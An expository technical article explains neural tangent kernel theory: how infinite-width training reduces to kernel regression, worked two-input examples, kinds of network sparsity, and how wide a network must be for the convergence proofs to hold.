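# The neural tangent kernel: infinite-width theory and how well it predicts finite, sparse networks

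## Networks, kernels and pruning: the background

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the similarity between two inputs to a neural network. It is computed from the gradients of the network's output, which describe how much the output would change if each parameter changed slightly. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018 and showed that it stays constant during training when the network's layers are infinitely wide. If such a network is trained to minimize squared error, its predictions, averaged over random starting points, match those of kernel regression, an older and much simpler method.

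Real networks have layers of finite width, and engineers often delete most of the weights to save memory and computation. Researchers still use the kernel on finite networks to trace a prediction back to training data or to look for the features behind it. It is not obvious whether a theory of infinite width justifies that use.

### Networks and their training

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an output; θ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside it, the parameters. In a fully connected network the computation runs through layers of units known as neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write layer l, up to a change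 of letters, as

hₗ = Wₗ aₗ₋₁ + bₗ,  aₗ = φ(hₗ),

where a₀ is the input, Wₗ the matrix of weights, bₗ the vector of biases and φ the activation function. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, h), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without some such nonlinearity the whole stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map.

The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, and the width n is the number of neurons in each. For example, a network with 784 inputs (one per pixel of a 28 by 28 image), two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output has 784,000 weights into the first hidden layer, 1,000,000 between the hidden layers and 1,000 into the output. Doubling the width doubles the number of weights into the first hidden layer and into the output, but quadruples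 the number between the hidden layers, so in wide networks nearly all the weights are between hidden layers. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the width is the number of channels, one per filter, instead of the number of neurons.

The standard way to initialize a network before training is to draw each weight at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/n, where n is the number of neurons that feed into the layer. Dividing by n keeps the signal from growing with the width, because a sum of n independent random terms has n times the variance of one term. Each draw gives a different function, so we learn little about the initialization method from a single network. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, therefore studies the whole ensemble of possible draws and its average prediction. Checking such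 an average experimentally requires training several copies of the network from different random starts.

Training requires N examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and a loss that measures the misfit. Most of the theory uses the squared loss,

ℒ(θ) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent lowers it by repeating the step θ ← θ − η∇ℒ(θ), where the gradient ∇ℒ points in the direction of steepest increase and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Gradient flow is the continuous-time version,

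dθ/dt = −∇ℒ(θ),

which one reaches by letting η shrink to zero while counting time as η multiplied by the number of steps. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list this limit, next to infinite width, among those that simplify training enough to analyse.

How closely gradient flow approximates gradient descent depends on the learning rate η. With a single parameter w and loss ½(w − y)², each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − η. At η = 0.1, ten steps leave 35% of the error, and gradient flow over the same time leaves 37%. At η = 2.5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5 and training diverges, which gradient flow never does on this problem. In practice, engineers also compute each step from a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent), so a theorem about gradient flow describes actual training at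 best approximately.

### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. It must be symmetric, and it must equal the inner product of some list of features of the two inputs, though the list may be infinitely long. The plainest kernel is the inner product of the inputs themselves, which gives ordinary linear regression. As Simon and colleagues explain, the NTK takes the place of that plain kernel once one approximates a network as linear in its parameters, with the gradients at initialization serving as the features. (Engineers also call the filter of a convolutional layer a kernel. That is an unrelated use of the word.)

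For N training examples, the similarities between all pairs fill an N × N table, the Gram matrix K. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with the weights αᵢ chosen so that the predictions on the training examples equal their labels. That condition reads Kα = y, so α = K⁻¹y whenever K has an inverse.

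A case with two examples shows all the parts. Let the inputs be single numbers and let the kernel be k(x, x′) = 2 to the power −(x − x′)². Identical inputs then have similarity 1, inputs one unit apart ½, and inputs two units apart 1/16. Suppose the input 0 has label 3 and the input 1 has label 0. The Gram matrix has rows (1, ½) and (½, 1), and the condition on the weights becomes

α₁ + ½α₂ = 3,  ½α₁ + α₂ = 0,

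with the solution α₁ = 4, α₂ = −2. For the new input −1 the similarities are ½ and 1/16, and the prediction is 4 × ½ − 2 × 1/16 = 1.875. The example at 0 contributes 2 to that number and the example at 1 contributes −0.125. An input far from both gets a prediction near zero, because nothing in the training set resembles it.

The eigenvectors of K show which patterns in the labels are easy to fit. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training examples that multiplication by K only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Here the pattern (1, 1), in which both examples share a value, has eigenvalue 1.5, and the pattern (1, −1), in which they differ, has eigenvalue 0.5. The labels (3, 0) contain equal amounts of each, since (3, 0) = 1.5 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1).

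The labels can also be fitted gradually instead of in one step. If the predictions start at zero and change at a rate equal to K times the remaining error, the error along each eigenvector decays as e^(−λt), independently of the others. At t = 2, 95% of the shared pattern has been fitted but only 63% of the difference, and the predictions on the two training examples are about 2.37 and 0.48, moving toward 3 and 0. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2025) use the same relation between eigenvalues and speed in *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* to compare how quickly differently pruned networks train.

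Small eigenvalues also matter when an exact fit is unwanted, for instance because the labels are noisy. Kernel ridge regression adds a constant ρ to every diagonal entry of K before solving for the weights. The fit then keeps a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of each pattern, where λ is that pattern's eigenvalue. With ρ = 0.5, it keeps 75% of the shared pattern and 50% of the difference. A kernel therefore favors some patterns over others, regardless of the labels.

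The computation needed for exact kernel regression grows quickly with the number of training examples. The Gram matrix of 50,000 training images has 2.5 billion entries, and according to Halverson, the number of operations needed to invert such a matrix scales with the cube of the number of examples.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero and holding them there. The mask M is a matrix of the same shape as W, with a one for every weight kept and a zero for every weight removed, and the pruned layer uses the entry-by-entry product W ⊙ M. The density c is the fraction of weights kept, and the sparsity is 1 − c. At 90% sparsity, a layer with 1,000 neurons on each side keeps 100,000 of its million weights, and an average neuron receives input from 100 others instead of 1,000. One can choose the mask before, during or after training. Pruning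 at initialization, which fixes the mask before the first training step, is the easiest case to analyze theoretically. Removing whole neurons is a different operation because it leaves a narrower dense network.

How the density c changes as a network widens matters for any infinite-width theory. If c stays at 0.1 while the width n grows from 1,000 to 2,000, the average neuron goes from 100 inputs to 200, and the number of connections between two hidden layers still grows as n². Pham and colleagues point out that such networks are called "sparse" only by convention in the field. In graph theory they count as dense, and the limit that the paper proposes assumes that they are dense in this sense.

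The alternative is to fix the number of surviving weights, so that the density falls as the width rises. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A theorem that assumes a constant fraction of weights survives does not, by itself, cover networks widened this way.

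Activation sparsity means zeros in the outputs of neurons rather than in the weights. These zeros fall in different places for different inputs, so Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) call this sparsity "ephemeral" in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*. Even an unpruned ReLU network has sparse activations, because at initialization a neuron's weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and about half the neurons therefore output zero on any given input. A layer can also have far more activations than weights. Tasou and colleagues count about 1.4 million input and output activations and 9,216 weights in one early convolutional layer of the image classifier Inception-V3.

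A model can have sparse weights and sparse activations to very different degrees. Gao and colleagues also made the activations in their transformers sparse, but only mildly, with one in four nonzero. They classify mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their blocks on each input, as dense in weights because almost none of the weights are zero.

"Sparse" can also describe the function a network has to learn, whether or not the network itself is sparse. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) studies the k-junta, a function of many yes-or-no inputs whose value depends on only k of them. A standard test case is the sparse parity, in which each of d inputs is +1 or −1 and the label is the product of k of them. The other d − k inputs do not affect the label, and the learner does not know which they are.

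Sparse parities are hard to learn by kernel regression with the NTK because their eigenvalues are small. According to *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026), if all combinations of the d inputs are equally likely, the eigenvalue for a parity of k inputs shrinks as d⁻ᵏ, and the number of training examples needed grows at least as dᵏ. For three relevant inputs out of 100, this lower bound is a million examples, up to a constant factor. Yet a ReLU network can represent the same function with a number of neurons proportional to k.

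Sparsity in a network's connections is separate from sparsity in the function it computes. A dense network can compute a sparse parity, which depends on only a few inputs, and a heavily pruned network can compute a function of all its inputs. The two properties coincide when a pruning mask happens to remove the connections from the irrelevant inputs, in which case pruning has done part of the learning by selecting the relevant ones. A result about one kind of sparsity therefore needs a further argument before it can be applied to another.

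### Interpretability and the two questions

Researchers use interpretability methods to explain what a trained network does. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given prediction, while other methods look for the input features the network uses and the internal steps that combine them. Weight sparsity may make these features and steps easier to find. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

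Kernel regression looks attractive because it writes each prediction as a sum of one term per training example, and the eigenvectors of its Gram matrix are candidate features. These properties may not carry over to a real network.

The question here is whether the infinite-width theory predicts how a finite network behaves after training, whether the network has all its weights or only a few of them. Simon and colleagues value the linearized network as a solvable case but call it unrealistic, mainly because its internal representations do not adapt to the data.

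Whether an interpretability method needs the infinite-width theory to be right depends on how it uses the kernel. Gradients can be computed in a finite network at any point in training, and their inner products taken, without assuming anything about width. A method that uses only these inner products may still work where the infinite-width prediction fails, but one that replaces the trained network with kernel regression on the infinite-width kernel relies on that prediction being accurate.

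## How infinite width turns training into kernel regression

One hidden layer is enough to derive the theory. Take a network with n hidden neurons, no biases and a single output,

f(x; θ) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ · x),

where wⱼ holds the weights into neuron j, vⱼ is the weight from that neuron to the output, and θ lists all of these numbers. Every weight starts as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. The standard initialization instead gives the output weights a variance of 1/n and omits the factor 1/√n. Both versions produce the same random functions at the start, but their gradients differ. Most of the theory uses the version with the factor outside, known as the NTK parameterization.

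### From parameters to outputs

For the squared loss, gradient flow moves the parameters according to

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ).

The loss here is a sum over the examples. Averaging would only slow training by a factor of N. By the chain rule, the output on any input x, inside or outside the training set, changes at the rate ∇f(x; θ) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

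Θₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θₜ) · ∇f(x′; θₜ).

The function Θₜ is the neural tangent kernel at time t. It is large when the same small changes to the parameters would raise the output on both inputs, so that fitting x′ also moves the output on x. Now let f stand for the column of outputs on the N training examples, y for their labels and Θₜ for the N × N Gram matrix. The training outputs then obey

df/dt = −Θₜ (f − y).

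The derivation so far is exact. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues prove the equation for a network of any width by simple differentiation. Halverson remarks that the derivation takes three lines but the resulting kernel looks hopeless to work with. It contains a sum over every parameter, changes as the parameters change, and depends on the random initialization.

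The kernel would be constant if the network were linear in its parameters. Near the starting point θ₀, any smooth network is approximately linear:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This first-order expansion is still nonlinear in the input x, because the gradient contains φ. But it is linear in θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is constant and Θₜ equals Θ₀ throughout training.

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved two results that make this description exact at infinite width. In that limit, Θ₀ converges at initialization to a non-random kernel Θ, and Θₜ stays equal to Θ during training.

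### Why the kernel is not random at initialization

The derivative of f with respect to vⱼ is φ(wⱼ · x)/√n, and the derivative with respect to wⱼ is vⱼ φ′(wⱼ · x) x/√n. Multiplying the gradients for two inputs and adding up gives

Θ₀(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ [φ(wⱼ · x) φ(wⱼ · x′) + vⱼ² φ′(wⱼ · x) φ′(wⱼ · x′) (x · x′)].

The two factors of 1/√n multiply to give 1/n, so the kernel is an average over n independent neurons. By the law of large numbers, it converges to its expected value, and the deviation shrinks as 1/√n.

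To calculate the size of that deviation for the ReLU, let φ(z) = √2 max(0, z), where the √2 compensates for the half of the signal that the ReLU removes. For an input of length one, each neuron makes a random contribution to Θ₀(x, x) with mean 2 and standard deviation √12, or about 3.5. The kernel averages these contributions, so its mean is also 2, but its standard deviation is about 0.35 at width 100 and 0.035 at width 10,000.

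The output stays random however wide the network is. It is a sum of n terms of random sign, divided by √n instead of n, so by the central limit theorem it tends to a Gaussian variable with a fixed variance. Radford Neal observed in the 1990s that such a network, in the limit of infinite width, is a draw from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The covariance of this process, the expected product of the outputs on x and x′, is the average of φ(w · x) φ(w · x′) over random w. This covariance is also the first of the two terms in the kernel.

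### Why the kernel stays constant during training

Every derivative of f contains a factor 1/√n, so each weight moves at a speed of order 1/√n times the current errors. If the errors shrink exponentially, each weight travels a total distance of order 1/√n. The output is a sum over n neurons with a factor 1/√n in front, and each neuron's movement contributes another 1/√n, so the output changes by an amount of order n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. The network can therefore correct its errors even though no single weight moves much.

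The kernel changes much less than the output because it is an average over neurons. Each neuron's term changes by an amount of order 1/√n, so the average of n terms also changes by at most order 1/√n. Jacot and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive, since hidden layers are supposed to learn good representations of the data, yet each hidden neuron's activation hardly changes. They answer that the many tiny changes together have a significant effect on the output.

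As it stands, this argument is circular. The weights move little because the errors vanish quickly, but the errors vanish quickly only if the kernel's eigenvalues stay away from zero, which depends on the weights moving little. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) resolve this circularity for a ReLU network in which gradient flow trains only the first layer. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width Gram matrix. As long as every weight vector stays within some small distance R of its starting point, where R does not depend on n, the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical kernel remains above λ₀/2. During that time the errors fall at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), so no weight vector moves more than a constant times 1/(λ₀√n). For large n this bound is less than R, so no weight vector ever reaches distance R.

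The ReLU's slope jumps when the input to a neuron changes sign, and the proof by Jacot and colleagues excludes such jumps by assuming a bounded second derivative. Du and colleagues instead count the neurons that can switch on or off during training. On an input x of length one, a neuron whose weights w move by at most R can switch only if |w · x| was initially below R. At initialization w · x is a standard Gaussian variable, so only a fraction of about 0.8R of the neurons can switch. With R of order 1/√n, nearly all neurons keep the same on-off pattern throughout training.

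Jacot and colleagues checked the claim on networks with three hidden layers, using ten random starts at each width. After 200 steps of gradient descent, the kernel had grown visibly at width 500 and was almost unchanged at width 10,000. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured the drift on 128 images of handwritten digits and found that it shrank with width at a rate closer to 1/n than to the guaranteed 1/√n. This is probably because each wⱼ moves in proportion to vⱼ, which is positive as often as negative, so the individual changes largely cancel in the average.

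### The solution and the final predictor

With a constant kernel, the equation for the training outputs has the solution

fₜ = y + e^(−Θt) (f₀ − y),

where the matrix exponential again shrinks the error along each eigenvector by e^(−λt). For a new input x, write Θ(x, X) for the row of its similarities to the N training inputs. Then

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θt)) (y − f₀).

If all eigenvalues are positive, the exponential vanishes in the end and leaves

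f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ f₀].

The first term is kernel regression with weights α = Θ⁻¹y. The term in brackets is the random starting function minus a kernel-regression fit to its values on the training set. It is zero on every training input. On other inputs its mean over random starts is zero, so averaging over many starts removes it, but it remains in a single network even at infinite width.

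Two common methods remove the leftover from the initial output f₀ in a single network. Arora and colleagues multiply the network's output by a small constant, so that f₀ is close to zero. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) uses a mirrored initialization, which pairs neurons that cancel so that f₀ is exactly zero.

Training fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first because of how the examples' gradients combine. Let e be a unit eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ. Then λ = eᵀΘe, which equals the squared length of Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), the gradient for changing the outputs in the pattern e. When the terms of this sum reinforce each other, λ is large and a small movement of the parameters changes the outputs a lot. When they nearly cancel, the same change requires a longer movement and more time.

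The speeds can differ greatly. For 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the loss now averaged over the examples, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs almost exactly to the constant pattern, in which all outputs shift together. Training halves an error in this pattern by t = 15, but takes until about t = 640 to halve an error in the second. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the fit is exact, because the patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier.

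Jacot and colleagues also tested the prediction directly by setting the target to the starting function plus half of the second pattern. An infinitely wide network would move to this target in a straight line. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider ones strayed less from the line. The narrower ones converged faster, which they attribute to the kernel growing during training, since a larger kernel acts like a larger learning rate.

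### Two inputs worked through

For the ReLU network above, the expected value of the kernel has a closed form. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, write it for inputs of length one as

Θ(x, x′) = u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u),

κ₀(u) = 1 − arccos(u)/π,

κ₁(u) = u κ₀(u) + √(1 − u²)/π,

where u is the cosine of the angle between x and x′. The quantity κ₀ is twice the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. The term uκ₀ comes from the gradients of the first layer and κ₁ from those of the second. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) uses the same kernel to study in what order diffusion models, which generate images, pick up the structure of their data.

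Two training inputs on the unit circle at 0° and 60° have u = 0.5. A third of all neurons are active on both, which gives κ₀ = 0.667. At this angle κ₁ = 0.609, so Θ = 0.333 + 0.609 = 0.942. An input compared with itself has u = 1 and Θ = 2. The Gram matrix has rows (2, 0.942) and (0.942, 2). Its eigenvalues are 2.942 for the shared pattern (1, 1) and 1.058 for the difference (1, −1).

Let the labels be 1 and 0, and let the output start at zero. The labels contain half of each pattern, so at time t the two training outputs are

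½(1 − e^(−2.942t)) ± ½(1 − e^(−1.058t)).

The table follows them over time, together with the output on an unlabeled input halfway between, at 30°.

| Time t | Output at 0° (label 1) | Output at 60° (label 0) | Output at 30° (no label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |

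The output at 60° is correct before training begins. Fitting the other example pulls it up to about 0.18, because the two gradients overlap, and training then pushes it back down. The halfway input is equally similar to both examples, so its output depends only on the shared pattern and has moved 95% of the way to its final value at t = 1.

The weights of the final predictor are α₁ = 0.643 and α₂ = −0.303. A new input at −60° has similarity 0.942 to the first example and −0.058 to the second, so the prediction, averaged over random starts, is 0.606 + 0.017 = 0.62. Unless the starting output is set to zero, an individual network's prediction at that point has a standard deviation of about 0.75, larger than the average prediction.

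### Training only the last layer

The NTK is easy to confuse with an older kernel, which describes a network whose hidden weights stay at their random values while training adjusts only the output weights vⱼ. Arora and colleagues call such networks "weakly-trained" and those with every layer trained "fully-trained". When the hidden weights are frozen, f is exactly linear in the trained weights at any width. The second term of the kernel disappears, and the remaining term converges to κ₁, the covariance of the Gaussian process at initialization.

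On the two training inputs above, this kernel has eigenvalues 1.609 and 0.391, compared with 2.942 and 1.058 for the NTK. Training is slower, and at t = 1 the outputs have reached only 0.56 and 0.24. The final predictions also differ, averaging 0.86 at −60°, where full training gives 0.62.

The two kinds of training also differ statistically. Lee and colleagues show that training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, from a random start, amounts to drawing a function from the Bayesian posterior obtained by taking the Gaussian process as the prior and conditioning it on the labels. Full training gives no such posterior. Its average prediction matches the posterior mean for a prior with covariance Θ, as Jacot and colleagues point out, but the random starting functions have covariance κ₁ instead of Θ, so the spread around the average does not match that posterior's spread.

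Training the first layer makes finer detail easier to fit. Bietti and Mairal break functions on the unit sphere in p dimensions into spherical harmonics, the counterpart of sine waves. Harmonics of higher degree k oscillate faster. The nonzero eigenvalues fall as k⁻ᵖ for the NTK and at least as fast as k^(−p−2) for κ₁, the kernel for training only the last layer. On a circle, where p = 2, doubling the frequency divides the NTK eigenvalue by about 4 and the κ₁ eigenvalue by about 16 or more.

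The drawback is that the NTK's feature map is less smooth. Bietti and Mairal prove that this map, which takes an input to its feature vector, is not Lipschitz, meaning that no constant bounds how far the features move relative to the input. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) disputes the result, but it considers Θ(x, y) as a function of x with y held fixed. That function is Lipschitz near y, but the feature map is not, because the distance between two feature vectors shrinks only as the square root of the distance between the inputs.

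### Deeper networks and other architectures

With more hidden layers, the kernel follows from a recursion that Jacot and colleagues derived, given here without biases. It tracks two quantities for each pair of inputs: the covariance Σˡ of the signals that leave hidden layer l, and the kernel Θˡ of the network cut off after that layer. Both start as the inner product x · x′. For each further layer,

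Σˡ = E[φ(a) φ(b)],

Dˡ = E[φ′(a) φ′(b)],

Θˡ = Θˡ⁻¹ Dˡ + Σˡ,

where a and b are Gaussian variables with the covariances that the previous layer supplies. The term Σˡ is the contribution of the newest layer of weights. The product Θˡ⁻¹Dˡ is the contribution of all earlier layers, reduced by the factor Dˡ because their influence has to pass through neurons that may be switched off.

For the ReLU and inputs of length one, the recursion only requires applying κ₁ and κ₀ repeatedly. In the example with u = 0.5, a second hidden layer gives Σ² = κ₁(0.609) = 0.684 and D² = κ₀(0.609) = 0.708. The kernel between the two inputs is then 0.942 × 0.708 + 0.684 = 1.351, and the kernel between an input and itself is 3. The similarity relative to the diagonal drops slightly, from 0.47 to 0.45.

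The proof for deep networks is by induction over the layers. Once the earlier layers are infinitely wide, the inputs to the next layer's neurons are independent Gaussian variables, so the law of large numbers applies to that layer as it did in the single-hidden-layer case. In the limit, a network with several outputs behaves like several separate networks, so the same argument covers it.

The same reasoning extends to architectures that share weights. In a convolutional network, the number of channels goes to infinity, and the recursion runs over pairs of image positions as well as pairs of images. Arora and colleagues gave the first efficient exact algorithm for this kernel, and Bietti and Mairal derived a version that allows general pooling between layers. According to *Depth-induced NTK* (2025), later work covered residual networks, graph networks and models based on attention, the mechanism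 in transformers. Huang and Deng note that researchers can use these kernels to compare architectures at infinite width without training any parameters.

### The theorems and their assumptions

The theorems grew stronger within about a year. By 2018, others had extended Neal's observation to deep networks, but only to random or weakly trained ones. Jacot and colleagues then analyzed training itself over any finite time, taking the layer widths to infinity one after another, in a proof that Arora and colleagues describe as slightly heuristic. Lee and colleagues let all widths grow together and showed that, with probability close to one, the output of a network of width n stays within order 1/√n of its linearized version throughout training. Arora and colleagues proved a guarantee for finite widths. If a ReLU network is sufficiently wide and its initial output is small, its prediction on a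 given test input is within any chosen distance of kernel regression's, with high probability.

These results differ in detail, but they share a list of conditions.

- The initial weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero. Their variance helps determine the limiting kernel, along with the activation function and the depth.
- The parameterization contains the factor 1/√n. Under other scalings the kernel can change during training even at infinite width. The standard parameterization gives the same behavior if the learning rate shrinks as 1/n, because its gradients are larger. Jacot and colleagues compare their learning rate of 1.0 to one of 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100.
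- The activation function has a bounded slope that itself changes at a bounded rate. The ReLU violates the second half of this condition and has its own proofs.
- Training follows gradient flow, or gradient descent on the full training set in small steps. Lee and colleagues require a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where the two values are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. In the example with two inputs this threshold is 0.5.
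- The loss is squared error. The kernel also stays constant for other losses, provided that the errors driving the training have a bounded total over time. However, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, leads to an equation that one has to solve numerically. Under that loss some outputs grow indefinitely, and Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearized version can become much larger late in training.
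- The depth is fixed while the width grows.
- The dataset is fixed as well, and its Gram matrix has no zero eigenvalue.

The condition on depth matters because the infinite-width and infinite-depth limits do not combine well. As the ReLU recursion is repeated, the similarity between any two different inputs, relative to the diagonal, tends to ¼. All inputs then look equally unlike each other, and kernel regression gives the same answer at every new point. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud and Carvalho (2025) describe the usual conclusion, that the solution at great depth is trivial because it no longer depends on the data, and set out to challenge it.

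The condition on the dataset excludes some simple cases. Du and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue is positive if no two inputs are parallel, which is true of most real datasets. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x for any weights, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. If a dataset contains enough pairs of opposite points, the network therefore cannot fit some sets of labels at any width. Adding biases removes this restriction.

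The dataset also stays fixed as the width grows, so the number of neurons eventually exceeds any function of the number of examples. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the error of the linearized network grew with dataset size and shrank with width. The infinite-width theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a network of ordinary width trained on a large dataset.

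## How wide a network must be

The theorems so far hold as the width n tends to infinity, while a real network may have a few hundred or a few thousand neurons per layer. The width needed for a proof to guarantee kernel-like training is many orders of magnitude larger than the width at which networks actually come close to it.

### A guarantee with explicit widths

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote out the convergence argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation function such as tanh. Gradient flow on the squared loss trains both layers of weights but leaves the biases at their initial values. Zhu draws n/2 neurons at random, duplicates each one and gives the two copies output weights +1 and −1, so the initial output is exactly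 zero.

The only assumption about the data is that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the infinite-width Gram matrix is positive. If the network is also wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the training errors r = f − y satisfy

‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ₀t/2).

The proof first bounds how far the kernel's Gram matrix at initialization is likely to be from its expected value. This matrix is an average of n/2 independent random matrices, one per pair of neurons, so the matrix Bernstein inequality applies. Zhu uses the inequality separately for the gradients with respect to the output weights and the hidden weights, allowing each part an error of λ₀/4. The smallest eigenvalue of the initial Gram matrix is then at least λ₀/2.

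To limit the kernel's drift during training, Zhu bounds how far each neuron moves, using a bootstrap argument like the one Du and colleagues used for the ReLU. This bound implies that the kernel drifts by less than λ₀/4. Zhu assumed the bound on movement in the version first submitted for review, but derives it in the final version. There, Zhu also proves that the gradient flow exists and is unique, which people usually assume in informal proofs.

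The decay of the error follows in one line. Since the smallest eigenvalue never falls below λ₀/4,

d‖r‖²/dt = −2 rᵀΘₜr ≤ −(λ₀/2) ‖r‖².

Zhu calculated the required widths for tanh on ten random sets of inputs from the unit sphere, allowing a 1% chance of failure. The table lists the widths for the median and smallest of the ten values of λ₀.

| | 16 training points in 8 dimensions | 32 training points in 16 dimensions |
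|---|---|---|
| Range of λ₀ | 0.048 to 0.066 | 0.054 to 0.086 |
| Width for concentration | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ |
| Width for the drift bound | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The drift bound requires so much more width because it multiplies several worst-case estimates. With 16 points and λ₀ = 0.048, Zhu's formulas allow each neuron to move by up to 4,000/√n and the kernel to drift by up to 224 times that amount. The drift must stay below λ₀/4, or 0.012, so √n must exceed 75 million. In general, the required width grows as N⁴/λ₀⁴, where N is the number of training points. Even at the lower figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons, with eight inputs each, the network would have more than 20 quadrillion trainable weights.

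### Why a sufficient width is not a necessary one

The theorem gives a sufficient width, which depends on how tightly the proof bounds each quantity. Narrower networks may behave the same way.

Zhu's work on the concentration step shows how loose the width bound can be. The matrix Bernstein inequality needs a bound on the variance of the random matrices, and the standard choice assumes that every pair of neurons contributes as much as it could. Zhu instead estimated the variance for the actual inputs. For the same network and a deviation of 0.3, the required width fell from 400,108 to a median of 8,903 with 16 points, and from 1.7 million to 16,797 with 32. Zhu has not yet built the sharper bound into the full theorem, and it would not reduce the far larger width needed for the drift.

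How one measures distance between parameters also matters. The usual bound on the gap between a network and its linearized version is half the largest second derivative times the squared movement of the parameters. If movement is measured by the neuron that moves farthest, the second derivative can be of order √n, and the bound grows with width. With the Euclidean length of the whole parameter vector, the bound shrinks as 1/√n.

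Bounds for deep networks have the same problem. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2020) reports that the width Arora and colleagues require for the initial kernel to be close to its limit grows with depth L as L⁶ log L. Doubling the depth multiplies this width by more than 64. In the paper's own measurements, doubling the width was enough to compensate for doubling the depth.

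Experiments also suggest that networks of ordinary width match the kernel much more closely than the bounds guarantee. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of width 64 to 512 with gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel. The task is to learn a quadratic function of points on a sphere in five dimensions. As the width grows, the network's predictions get closer to the kernel's, and its test error approaches the kernel's test error. The target is smooth and the inputs have few dimensions, so harder problems may need more width.

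### How fluctuations build up with depth

The initial kernel of a finite network varies with its random starting weights. The relative variance of Θ₀(x, x), its variance divided by its squared mean, measures this variation. For the ReLU network with one hidden layer analyzed earlier, the mean was 2 and the variance was 12/n, so the relative variance is 3/n.

In a deeper network the signal passes through one random layer after another. Take ReLU layers whose weights have variance 2/n. Each neuron in a layer contributes 2 max(0, z)² to the average that sets the signal's squared length, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. This contribution has mean 1 and variance 5. The layer therefore multiplies the squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. Over L layers these factors multiply, and the mean square of their product is

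(1 + 5/n)ᴸ ≈ e^(5L/n).

At width 100, the squared length after one layer has a standard deviation of 22% of its mean. After 20 layers, the standard deviation is 129% of the mean, although the mean is unchanged.

The gradient is multiplied by similar factors as it passes back through the network. For a single input, the kernel is a sum over layers. Each layer's term is the squared length of the signal entering the layer times the squared length of the gradient passed back to it, so each term contains a random factor from nearly every layer.

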